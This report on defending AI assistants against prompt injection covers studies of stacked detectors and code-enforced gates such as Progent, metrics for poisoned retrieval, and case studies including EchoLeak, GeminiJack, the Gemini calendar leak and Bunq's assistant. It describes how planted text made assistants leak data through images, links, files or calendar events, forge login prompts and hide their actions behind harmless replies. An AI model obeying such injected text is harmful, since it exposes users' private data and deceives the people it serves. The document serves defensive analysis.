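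That result gives limited support to stacking defenses. The attacker was a single model with a fixed number of tries, much weaker than the swarm that Kurakin and colleagues built, and it sent its messages directly to the assistant. In the earlier single-layer runs, the attacker often made no progress for hundreds of rounds and then got almost everything at once, so 500 rounds without progress don't guarantee that later attempts would fail.

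The layers in the numerical example fail together because they all evaluate the same text. A list of approved image addresses doesn't depend on the ticket's wording, so it would still work after a ticket had fooled all three models. This is the main argument for adding a different kind of control before adding a second detector.

### Do rules enforced in code hold up better?

In the same experiment, Deep and colleagues tested a filter in ordinary code that blocked any answer containing pieces of the standing instructions. None of the 15,000 attacks got past it, half against the filter alone and half against the filter combined with the other defences. The researchers conclude that security boundaries belong in application code.

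The perfect score partly results from how the researchers measured leaks. The filter searches the answer for strings from the instructions, and the program that scored leaks searched for much the same strings. An answer that revealed a secret in an altered form would have escaped both and been recorded as no leak. Several of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences.

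Liu and colleagues tested a filter of this sort that removed short stretches of text matching the protected documents. Word-for-word copying of longer passages fell to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adjusting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a system running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The filter checked only for copied text, so it could miss facts stated in different words.

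Controls on actions avoid some of this trouble, because a refund either happens or doesn't. But Narisetty and colleagues point out that designers have tested these controls mostly on fixed attacks, the same kind of testing that earned the twelve defences above their good reputations. They know of no result showing that action controls would fail in the same way, and they tested whether one of them, Progent, would. In Progent, ordinary code checks every tool call against rules that a language model writes for each request.

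They ran Progent on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the writer of the rules. They took the first eight user tasks in three of the benchmark's simulated settings, paired each task with every planted attack, and repeated the study three times. Besides the benchmark's standard attack, they wrote one aimed at the model that writes the rules, since wording can influence only that part of Progent. The last column of the table shows the share of user tasks the agent completed under the standard attack.

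| Setting | Attack success, no defence | With Progent | With Progent, adapted attack | Tasks completed, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% and 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% and 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% and 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% and 27.1% |

Progent held up against the adapted attack, which did no better than the standard one. In earlier tests with GPT-4o as the agent, Progent's designers had attacked the model that writes its rules and found a similar range of success rates, roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

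Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge, however, that this is a small result. The office tasks don't test the defence, because the agent was asked only to read and summarise, and it ignored the planted instructions even without a defence. In the other two settings, the defence reduced average attack success from 38.7% to 6.4%, and the adapted attack, a single handwritten template, succeeded 4.0% of the time. The researchers suspect that the template's gentler wording, meant to reassure the model that writes the rules, also made the agent less likely to obey. The low figure may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Comparing this 2.6% with the 90% that Nasr and colleagues achieved would be misleading, because the effort behind the two attacks was so different.

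Progent reduced the agent's task completion rate from 45% to 27% and increased the number of model calls per task about 15-fold. Progent's designers had found almost no loss in task completion, but they used GPT-4o to write the rules. A model as small as Qwen2.5-7B may well write rules that block legitimate steps, so a company with a stronger model should lose less. It still can't assume the loss is zero without measuring it on its own tasks.

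Narisetty and colleagues would most like to see next an attack that stays entirely within the permitted actions, such as the stranger's refund of 45 when the employee has asked the assistant to process refunds. A gate can work perfectly and still not help against such an attack. But the attacker then needs an allowed action that happens to be profitable, rather than just better words as with a detector, and the company can count those actions in advance.

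### Blocked answers and new wrong answers

The attack success rate, the metric used so far, doesn't measure how a defence affects all the other answers. This effect matters a great deal when the attack is a false statement and the defence rewrites what the model reads.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, had a system answer every question four times, with and without planted passages in the search results, and with and without the defence. They could then see what happened to each individual question. If *P* is the share of questions on which the defence removes the attacker's false answer, and *J* the share on which it introduces that answer where it had been absent, the real gain under attack is

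N = P − J

One of the defences was TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious passages and then has the model settle conflicts between the rest and its own knowledge. Dahal and Xiong tested it with Llama 3 8B and one planted passage on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need more than one document to answer. Without a defence, 60 answers contained the attacker's false answer. TrustRAG removed the false answer from 20 of them but introduced it into 20 others, so the total was still 60. Counting only the removals would make TrustRAG appear to have stopped a third of the attacks.

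Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 changed pairs of answers. They found that 16 of the 20 apparent successes were genuine, but only 6 of the 20 apparent failures. In the other 14, the defended answer mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it. For example, if the kettle assistant correctly reports that one ticket claims a five-year warranty but the manual gives two, a program that searches the answer for "five-year" will record a successful attack. By their count, TrustRAG produced a net gain of 10 questions in 100, compared with zero from string matching and 20 from counting only blocked attacks.

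The scoring method can reverse the ranking of defences. The next table shows results for 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, again with one planted passage. One column counts answers that contain the false claim, and the other counts answers that a second language model judged to endorse it. KeywordAgg is an adaptation of RobustRAG, the voting method described earlier.

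| Defence | Answers containing the false claim | Answers judged to endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| Warning in the prompt about unreliable evidence | 70 | 55 |
| KeywordAgg | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |

KeywordAgg is slightly ahead when measured by string matching, but TrustRAG is well ahead when measured by the judge. The warning, a sentence telling the model to be careful, did harm on both measures. On HotpotQA it raised endorsed false answers from 35 to 61, which should worry any company that relies mainly on such a warning.

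The judge is imperfect too. It agreed with human readers in 64 of the 69 cases where it gave a definite verdict, but it was undecided in another 26, which could include endorsements.

Subtracting the results on clean documents to isolate the effect of poisoning can also make a defence appear to help when it doesn't reduce the number of false claims under attack. On HotpotQA, string matching found the false claim in 60 answers under attack, both with and without TrustRAG. With nothing planted, it found the claim in 17 answers without TrustRAG and 29 with it. The increase due to planting was therefore 60 − 17 = 43 without the defence and 60 − 29 = 31 with it. The apparent improvement of 12 questions comes entirely from the additional false claims in the clean answers.

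Dahal and Xiong also tried detectors that measure how closely each retrieved passage matches the question and refuse to answer if the pattern looks unusual. With one planted passage among the five results on HotpotQA, two such detectors caught 59 of the 60 poisoned answers, at a threshold set to give about 1% false alarms. With five planted passages, they caught none of 96. Presumably one planted passage stands out from four ordinary ones, while five planted passages resemble each other. An attacker who knew about the detector could therefore beat it by planting more passages, without improving any of them. TrustRAG, by contrast, worked better with five planted passages than with one, cutting the number of answers containing the false claim from 96 to 32.

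It remains unclear whether TrustRAG keeps ordinary answers intact. On 200 questions from each dataset with no attack, the judge couldn't decide whether TrustRAG's answer was correct in 147 cases on HotpotQA and 139 on Natural Questions, compared with 80 and 66 for the undefended system. Some of those answers may be vague, and a vague answer counts as a success for the defence because it endorses nothing. The experiments used adapted versions of the published defences and mainly a small model, so they are more useful for learning how to measure defences than for choosing one.

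### A test that would settle the dispute

None of these studies tests both stacked model-based controls and rules in code against the same strong attacker, so their results can't be compared directly. A test that did so would run four versions of one assistant: undefended, with only model-based layers, with only deterministic limits on outputs and actions, and with both.

The attackers would know each design. They would include the strongest available model, since Kurakin and colleagues found that a weaker one can make a vulnerable system look perfect. They would also include paid people, who did better than the automated search in the 2025 experiment. They should be free to plant several documents. For action controls, Narisetty and colleagues add attacks that forge labels about where a text came from, persuade the person who approves requests, or leak information through the order of events.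 Half the attackers might receive full feedback after each try, and the other half only what a customer filing a ticket would see. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the danger depends on practice with full feedback.

The testers would have to score three outcomes separately, because different controls address them:

| Outcome | What would count as a success for the attacker |
|---|---|
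| Forbidden action or leak | A refund above the limit, or customer data sent to an unlisted server |
| Harm through a permitted action | An undeserved refund within the limit |
| False answer | The assistant endorses the planted claim, as judged by a person |

Every version would also answer the same questions with no attack, as in the experiments by Dahal and Xiong. The testers would record wrong answers the defence introduced, tasks the agent failed to finish, and how often it stopped to ask for approval. As in the company's own retrieval test, about 370 scenarios without a successful attack would put the rate of forbidden actions below 1%. People with no stake in any of the defences should run the test. *PIArena* (2026) already provides a shared platform that runs published defences against an adaptive attack. However, the eight defences in its evaluation all depend on a model's judgement,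 so somebody would first have to add controls such as Progent.

If the versions with deterministic gates kept forbidden actions near zero while the model-based layers failed, a company with a limited budget should build the gates first. If using both prevented no more forbidden actions than the gates alone, the model-based layers would add only false alarms for that purpose. They could still help against false answers, which a gate on actions doesn't affect. If the gates also failed, by whatever route, companies would have to stop any assistant that reads tickets from issuing refunds.

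## What attacks on deployed systems show about missing controls

Benchmarks run assistants on invented tasks, so attacks on commercial products are better evidence of how several controls work together in a system people already use. The table covers six such attacks from 2024 to 2026.

| Case | Who could write the text | How it entered the prompt | How the harm left the system | What the operator changed |
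|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, August 2024 | Any member of the workspace | Search covered all public channels, including ones the user had never joined | A link with a stolen key in its address, if the user clicked it | Slack first called the search behaviour intended, then patched the flaw |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025 | Anyone who could email an employee | Copilot searched the mailbox to answer a work question | An image request, passed on by a Microsoft Teams service | Microsoft fixed it on its own servers |
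| GeminiJack in Gemini Enterprise, December 2025 | Anyone who could share a document or send an email or invitation | An employee's search on a related topic returned it | An image request | Google separated two products and changed how they index and retrieve text |
| Google Calendar and Gemini, January 2026 | Anyone who could send an invitation | Gemini read event descriptions to answer a question about the user's day | A new calendar event that the attacker could often read | Google fixed it after the report |
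| Bunq's banking assistant, April 2026 | Anyone who could send the customer money | The assistant fetched recent payments with their descriptions | A false login request inside the bank's app | Bunq added mitigations, and the researchers helped to check them |
| ReLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, December 2026 | Anyone who could email an employee | Copilot processed the email during an ordinary request | An image request, a link in a generated file, or code that Copilot ran | Microsoft patched all three routes between September and November |

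All six are demonstrations. Security researchers built each attack, showed that it worked on the real product, and told the operator before they published.

### Ordinary questions retrieved the text

Only the Slack attack needed an account inside the organisation. In the other five cases, an outsider could send the injected text by email, shared file, calendar invitation or bank transfer, all of which people accepted from strangers long before they had AI assistants.

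*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test of the assistant at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers transferred €0.02 to the target customer and wrote instructions in the payment's description. When the customer asked to see recent payments, the assistant fetched the records and gave the model the description along with the amounts and dates.

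For the EchoLeak attack to work, a search engine first had to retrieve the attacker's email. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that an email about one subject would match only a few of an employee's questions. The researchers, then at Aim Security, therefore sent one long email with sections on many office subjects. After chunking, each section could match a different question.

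Separate stores would have kept that email out of most of those answers with few drawbacks, but not out of a summary of the day's messages.

The GeminiJack attack required only a shared file. SecurityWeek quotes Noma Security, which discovered it, on how an attacker could share a document about budgets without triggering a notification. When an employee later asked Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, to show the budgets, the assistant retrieved the document. Harang had warned of silently shared files the year before. Google could have limited searches to files that the user had opened or a colleague had written. A supplier's new price list would then be missing from answers until somebody opened it, which seems acceptable for most companies.

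The Slack case is the clearest example of confusing read permission with write permission. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attacker who created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. Slack's assistant, which answers questions from a workspace's messages, could search that channel on any member's behalf. Slack replied that all members may search public channels and that this was "intended behavior". Its reply was true, but it only covered who could read the attacker's message. The attack worked because an unvetted message could influence an answer that also drew on the user's private channels.

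Slack could have stopped the attack by searching only the channels that a user had joined, but much of what people want from workspace search is to find things in unfamiliar channels. Letting users choose the wider search when they need it would preserve more of that usefulness.

### Filters missed text that sounded like business

Ravia's team got past Microsoft's injection classifier by writing the email as if to its human recipient and never mentioning AI. The same team, now at the network security company Cato Networks, attacked Copilot again in 2026, this time using AI agents to generate and test the wording. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reports three new ways to steal data with an email. According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement.

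Bunq also had guardrails. Vissers and Van hamme found that the guardrails caught a crude injection with high confidence but were less effective against text that blended into ordinary payment data.

These cases fit Nasr and colleagues' finding that detectors fail against attackers who keep rewording their text. They can't show how often the filters work, because attacks the filters stopped never became case studies. Still, neither Microsoft nor Bunq could have relied on its filter alone.

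### Three controls in a row, each with a gap

In the Slack attack, the user asked for an API key they had stored in a private channel. The search returned both the user's message and the attacker's. The assistant replied with a false error message and asked the user to log in again through a link whose URL contained the key. PromptArmor also showed a version that stole no data, in which the link only led to the attacker's page.

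If an ordinary program had built every link from a numbered source message, the model could not have written either address. In a chat search, users would lose direct links to outside sites and would need one extra click to open the source message and find them. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Slack patched the flaw.

Copilot's defences were more elaborate. It removed outside links from answers, and the browser loaded images only from approved sites. But the link filter didn't recognise a less common way of writing a link, and one of the more than two dozen approved entries included a Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The classifier was a third control, and the researchers had time to study all three and find a separate gap in each. They didn't rely on a shared weakness like that of stacked detectors.

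The case study *EchoLeak* recommends a strict image policy or a signed proxy, either of which would have stopped the automatic leak. Microsoft would have had to route images from its own services through the proxy, and images from other sites would have disappeared from answers. According to the study, Microsoft's patches reportedly let companies keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts, which may cause Copilot to miss relevant information.

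Ravia knew of no setting that customers' administrators could have used to prevent the attack. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10, and said customers did not need to act.

GeminiJack also sent its data out in an image request, so the same image controls would have stopped it, with much the same drawbacks. Expert Insights' *GeminiJack Flaw Shows How A Single Poisoned Workspace File Could Hijack Enterprise* reports that Google made changes further upstream. It fully separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, its platform for building search tools, and changed retrieval and indexing in both so that they would not confuse content with instructions. If this works, it would also help against harms that don't involve images, but it is harder for an outsider to check than a list of approved sites.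 Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* notes that Noma reported the flaw in June 2025, on the day it found it, so six months passed before the public learned of it.

### New features opened new exits

Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes three routes by which ReLeak could get data out after Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak. Each route worked on its own.

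| Route out of Copilot | Why existing limits missed it | Control that would have closed it | Cost to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image address that Bing fetched | The browser's rules don't cover requests between servers | Remove any service that fetches arbitrary addresses from the approved list | Some web pictures no longer appear |
| A link in a generated Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file | A Microsoft background service visited the link | Stop the service from visiting links in files that Copilot has written | The service can no longer inspect the pages behind those links |
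| Code that Copilot ran in its sandbox | The researchers got past the sandbox's network limits | Block all outgoing traffic outside the sandbox, where the code can't alter the rule | Very little, since the sandbox was supposed to have no network access |

Bing had also been the relay in SearchLeak, which Varonis published in June 2026. Microsoft finished patching the Bing route in ReLeak on 15 November. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* points out an extra danger in the file route, where the background service could send the data after the conversation had ended. A check on the displayed answer would therefore have run too early to catch it.

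One earlier rule could have covered all three routes. Once Copilot had read an email from outside the organisation, ordinary code could have required approval before internal data went into an image address, a file or a program. But ordinary work also combines outside emails with internal data, as when a sales employee asks Copilot to answer a client's email using the project files. That employee would see approval requests for much of the day's work and might approve harmful ones too, since Anthropic's testers refused few of the dangerous commands they were shown.

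The better choice depends on how many features the assistant has. The kettle company's assistant shows answers in one window and can issue refunds, so its developers can list every exit and close each one with little effort. Copilot can write files, run code and call other Microsoft services, and each new feature may add an exit that nobody has listed. For Copilot and similar products, it is worth accepting more interruptions to limit what the assistant may do after reading outside text.

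### A calendar event the stranger could read

In the calendar attack, an attacker sent the user an invitation with instructions in its description, without using a link or image. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) explains that Gemini reads the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of a user's events so that it can answer questions about them. When the user asked about a particular day, Gemini summarised that day's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new event, and gave the user a harmless reply. Miggo Security, which discovered the attack, is quoted by The Hacker News as saying that the attacker could read the new event under many companies' calendar settings.

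Output validation in the chat window would have found nothing wrong, because the reply was harmless. FIDES permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read everything that went into it, and this rule would have blocked the event. Calendar software already stores who may see each event, so it has most of the information needed to apply the rule.

A simpler control would make every event Gemini creates private until the user shares it. A user who asks Gemini to arrange a meeting for five people would have to confirm the invitation once. Blocking Gemini from creating events once it has read an outsider's invitation would also work, but would prevent much ordinary scheduling.

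### Messages that people only had to believe

In the Bunq demonstration, the assistant showed the customer a request to log in again. The request appeared in the bank's own app and could mention real payments, so a careful customer who would delete a phishing email might well trust it. Nothing left the bank automatically, and limits on the assistant's actions would not have helped, because its only action was to display text.

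Vissers and Van hamme discussed several remedies with Bunq, including giving the assistant fewer transaction fields, separating data from instructions, restricting links and watching for unusual behaviour. They then confirmed with the bank that the measures it adopted fixed the flaw.

Removing payment descriptions would have stopped the attack most reliably, but people use them to recognise payments, and without them the assistant couldn't answer a question such as "which of these was the deposit for the flat?" Restricting links would inconvenience customers less, although a false message could still give a telephone number. For a plain request to see recent payments, the bank could let the model choose only the dates and have an ordinary program display the list. The customer would lose the conversational summary but see the same facts.

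A case from July 2026 involved no outbound channel that a control could have blocked. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) reports a test by the researcher Håkon Måløy, in which hidden text in a Word file made Copilot halve every financial figure in a new report. Copilot also copied the hidden text into that report. When Måløy used the report as a source for another draft, without the original file, Copilot halved the figures again.

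Microsoft first blocked the wording Måløy had used, then moved Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy says a reworded version worked a day later on GPT-5.6, and the attack still worked when he published. One repair relied on wording and the other on the model, and an attacker could get around both by rewriting the text.

Biba's low-water mark would have addressed the copying. The new report would take the low integrity level of the outside file, so the system could not treat it as a trusted internal document when writing the next draft. A person would then have to review every report that drew on an outside source, which could be most of them. A separate program could also compare each figure in the draft with the figures in its sources. It would catch halved amounts, but it would also flag legitimate totals and percentages that the sources don't contain.

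### What criminals did in 2026

Criminals plant text for AI systems to read. The public evidence from 2026 includes many crude attempts but little information about how many succeeded.

In April 2026, Google researchers reported on a search for prompt injections across the web. They looked for typical phrases in Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month. Gemini then judged whether each passage belonged on its page, and people checked the results. Many of the first matches were articles about prompt injection. Most of the real injections were pranks, requests about how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents away.

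A small number of injections tried to steal data or delete files, and these were mostly crude experiments by individual site owners. The number of malicious injections nevertheless grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Because that number was small to begin with, the rise is better evidence of growing interest than of widespread harm.

A search for familiar phrases would also miss an email like EchoLeak's, which sounded like office business. Common Crawl contains no private mailboxes, shared company files, calendars, payment descriptions or workspace chats, where researchers planted text in the six demonstrations. Google's finding that few attackers used advanced methods applies to public web pages, and the kettle company can infer little from it about attacks through its ticket form.

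Later reports describe attempts with clearer criminal aims:

- In July, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.
- In August, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents.
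- In October, the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign that carried hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant.

Barracuda's case most resembles the kettle ticket. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that the message looked like internal mail and carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader. If the reader ignored it, hidden text could make an assistant's summary describe the email as genuine or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. It also described an invoice email whose hidden text told the assistant to add a false urgent task to change a supplier's payment details.

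Barracuda recommends removing hidden text before a model reads an email. A support desk loses little by doing this, because customers rarely use hidden text, but an attacker can switch to visible text. For the invoice, a better control is the old rule that an employee confirms new bank details by calling a number already on file. The call takes a few minutes per change and works whether the false request came from an assistant or directly from an email.

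Some attackers target the security software. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March the company found scripts on its hosting platform that contained text meant to mislead its AI-based detection. A company that uses a model to scan tickets for attacks should expect text aimed at the scanner as well as the assistant.

Suppliers, as well as criminals and researchers, can plant instructions. In December 2026, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and their operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as a measure against abuse and said it would stop. A developer who labels everything from a large supplier as trusted would have given those prompts a higher integrity level than a customer's support ticket.

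### Who finds the flaws, and which failures stay hidden

Four of the six demonstrations concern Microsoft or Google products, which hold a great deal of data and whose flaws attract attention. Researchers have less reason to test an assistant that a medium-sized company built for its own staff, so the absence of such systems from the record doesn't show that they are safer.

SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* describes a partial exception. Rein Security found that a retailer's assistant filtered questions typed into its chat window more strictly than those typed into its search box. The researchers used the search box and say they eventually ran code on the retailer's systems. Rein Security withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons, and the flaw was still open four months later.

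Many who report these flaws also sell protection against them. Ravia's report ends by recommending guardrails that Aim Labs had developed, and Rein Security argues for monitoring that inspects an agent's internal steps. Selling protection gives them a reason to choose striking examples and to describe existing defences as inadequate. The operators' fixes are good evidence that the main flaws were real, but they don't show how typical those flaws are. Researchers seldom publish attacks that failed, so nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases.

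Successful attacks may leave few traces, and a victim who saw only a normal answer would have had no reason to complain. In the key theft, Slack's assistant cited only the victim's own private channel. The EchoLeak email included an instruction that Copilot not mention it, and Gemini gave the calendar user an ordinary reply. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected by EchoLeak, and Cato said it was not aware of any affected by ReLeak. Microsoft's statement is stronger because Microsoft runs the servers and can presumably search their records.

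None of the six cases depends on a planted false statement such as the five-year warranty, but this doesn't show that such attacks are rare, because they are even easier to miss. If the kettle assistant gives the wrong warranty period, an employee will probably blame the model or an old manual.

The kettle company could find more of its unnoticed failures by recording which chunks entered each prompt, who wrote them, and what the assistant then did. When a researcher publishes a new attack, the company could search those records for similar text and see which answers it reached. The records would contain customers' messages and private documents, so the company would have to display them as plain text and restrict who can read them.

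## How the remaining risk is measured, and who accepts it

Marking and detection stop some attacks, and rules in code stop the actions that developers thought to forbid. Neither reliably prevents an employee from believing a false answer. Companies deploy these assistants anyway, so someone must decide how much of the remaining risk to accept and answer for that decision if it goes badly.

### Two responses to a flaw that may never go away

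Writing for the NCSC, David C concludes that a system may be a poor use of a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" injection and prefers suppliers who understand how they reduce it. As companies build language models into most applications, he sees a risk of a wave of attacks like the one involving SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were central to many websites and few sites had protected themselves. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* cites breaches caused by SQL injection at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government.

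Developers largely accept this diagnosis and release products anyway. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) covers a browser in which ChatGPT can click and type for the user. OpenAI calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams. To find attacks before criminals do, it trained a model to write them. The model drafts an injection, a simulator shows how the browser agent would react, and the model revises the draft. The model can also see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't. One email it wrote made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks and sent the new version to all Atlas users.

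Anthropic took a similar position in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its report on tests of the model. It presented the results as progress but expected determined attackers with enough time to do better than the tests showed. Microsoft tries to design its assistants so that a successful injection causes no breach.

The NCSC and the developers therefore agree that some injections will succeed. David C asks whether the system can survive one, while OpenAI argues that continual testing makes attacks rarer and more expensive. OpenAI's argument is persuasive for harms that a company can absorb many times over, but much weaker where a single success would be ruinous. The NCSC's preferred remedy is to drop the model's privileges when it reads a stranger's text, but according to The Record, the remedy's author conceded that this would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

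The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, objects that the comparison with scams shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognise a scam but only the developer can repair the model. The objection is fair. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of sites where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. Logging out removes the agent's access to the user's account, whatever instructions a web page contains. Checking confirmation requests depends on attention that most of Anthropic's paid testers failed to give.

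Vendors also decide what counts as a flaw. Slack at first said the search behaviour behind its data leak was intended, and Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact on the user. The customer bears the risk of anything outside the vendor's definition, such as a false answer about a warranty.

The kettle company can tolerate an occasional undeserved refund, but perhaps not a hidden safety fault, because a leaking electric kettle can injure someone. If the company relied on the assistant to track whether complaints were rising, one planted ticket could delay a recall. The company should count leak complaints with an ordinary program, have a person read them, and use the assistant only for convenience.

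### What a fully obedient assistant could do

To find the remaining risks, the company can list who can write text that the assistant reads, what the assistant can read, and every way its output can have an effect. It then assumes that the model does exactly what an attacker wants, which avoids arguments about how clever an attack would have to be.

The list of readable data must cover everything the assistant can search on the employee's behalf, not just the chunks in the first prompt, because a model that obeys injected instructions could run further searches. The next table applies the method to the support assistant.

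| Route to harm | What the stranger could do | Limit enforced by code | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund request | Ask for any refund the tool allows | Cap of 80, and an employee's approval once a ticket is in the prompt | Employees approve bad requests, or a ticket arrives without its label |
| Image or link in the answer | Send out any record the employee can search | Images only from the company's server, and links built from document numbers | A flaw in the company's own server |
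| Page saved to the wiki | Plant text for later questions | The page takes the ticket's low integrity level | A colleague reads the page and believes it |
| Wording of the answer | Tell the employee anything | None | The employee acts on it |

The last row has no limit, so better code would not eliminate its risk. The company can only narrow the questions that tickets may influence, show employees where each claim came from, or stop using the assistant for decisions that a false answer could spoil.

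*Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) ranks additional controls by priority, including input validation, adversarial training and real-time monitoring. The company would still have to work out how often an attack would succeed against its own system.

### An estimate with invented numbers

Suppose that strangers file 200 hostile tickets a month, each asking for an undeserved refund, and that the company has not yet required approval for refunds. All the numbers in this example are invented. The expected number of successes a month is

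S = N × P(retrieved) × P(obeyed | retrieved) × P(passes the output check | obeyed)

N is the number of hostile tickets, and each later probability applies only to the tickets that got past the previous step. The table shows the calculation under an optimistic and a pessimistic set of assumptions.

| Step | Optimistic rate | Tickets left | Pessimistic rate | Tickets left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers file tickets | | 200 | | 200 |
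| Search returns the ticket | 5% | 10 | 90% | 180 |
| The model obeys it | 2% | 0.2 | 30% | 54 |
| The request passes the output check | 10% | 0.02 | 50% | 27 |

The first set gives about one success every four years, and the second gives nearly one a day. The results differ by a factor of 1,350, although no single assumption is absurd. Search might well return only a few carelessly written tickets, but in several experiments described earlier it returned specially prepared text almost every time.

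Real attackers are a mixture. If 195 of the tickets are crude and follow the optimistic rates, and five come from skilled attackers and follow the pessimistic ones, the total is

195 × 0.0001 + 5 × 0.135 ≈ 0.69 successes a month

The five skilled tickets account for 97% of the expected harm. A scanner that removed all 195 crude tickets would stop 97.5% of the 200 attacks but reduce the expected harm by only about 3%. A block rate measured on common attacks is therefore a poor measure of the remaining risk.

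The formula also counts each ticket only once, but a ticket about a common fault could enter 20 prompts before anyone deletes it. If each prompt gave the ticket an independent chance to succeed, the optimistic estimate would rise from 0.02 to 0.4 successes a month. The true figure would probably be lower than 0.4, because a ticket that fails against one prompt is likely to fail against similar ones.

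The risk depends on both how often attacks succeed and how much each success costs. With refunds capped at 80, even 27 successes a month cost at most 2,160. If the hostile tickets instead aim to steal customer records, and each theft costs the company 100,000, then the optimistic rate of 0.02 thefts a month gives an average loss of 2,000 a month, nearly the same. But the company would probably lose nothing for years and then lose 100,000 at once, so the owner of this risk has to ask whether the company could pay that in a single month.

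Suppose the company uses a deterministic control that blocks all refunds once a labelled ticket is in the prompt, but an import program fails to label 1% of tickets. If the unlabelled tickets are a random sample, the pessimistic estimate falls from 27 to 0.27. If an attacker discovers that tickets filed through the mobile app are never labelled, they can send every hostile ticket that way, and the estimate returns to 27. The company therefore learns more about such a control by looking for routes that leave tickets unlabelled than by testing thousands of wordings.

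### When the attacker tries again

Someone whose first ticket fails can file another. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In measurements of real models, attack success rises more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for that model, which Anthropic released in November 2025, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independent attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time with ten and 99% with a hundred.

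According to the system card, these results come from a benchmark of tool use, though some sources, including Narisetty and colleagues, describe them as results from coding tasks. The rates are high partly because Gray Swan picked attacks that worked on several models. In the separate coding test, attacks on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking (extra reasoning before it answers) succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% of the time with 200.

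A simple model reproduces the Gray Swan figures. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding on 63% of the test cases and no chance on the rest. One attempt then succeeds 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 34% and a hundred 63%. Other assumptions could fit these three numbers as well, but the general explanation is likely to be that some cases are harder than others. An attacker who has failed many times is probably working on a hard one.

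For the kettle company, an average can hide a few kinds of attack that usually succeed. If the assistant resists almost every order to issue a refund but usually obeys one that resembles a product recall notice, an attacker needs only to find the second kind. Testers should therefore report results for each type of attack and each goal, along with the overall rate. Narisetty and colleagues also conclude from the Opus 4.5 figures that a defence which fails more often under repeated attacks reduces the number of incidents but doesn't put an upper limit on it.

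### What the system cards for newer models add

Models have become harder to attack since then. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compared models on a set of indirect injections collected in a red-teaming competition. The last column below shows the values expected under independence.

| Model | One attempt | Fifteen attempts | Fifteen, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
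| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

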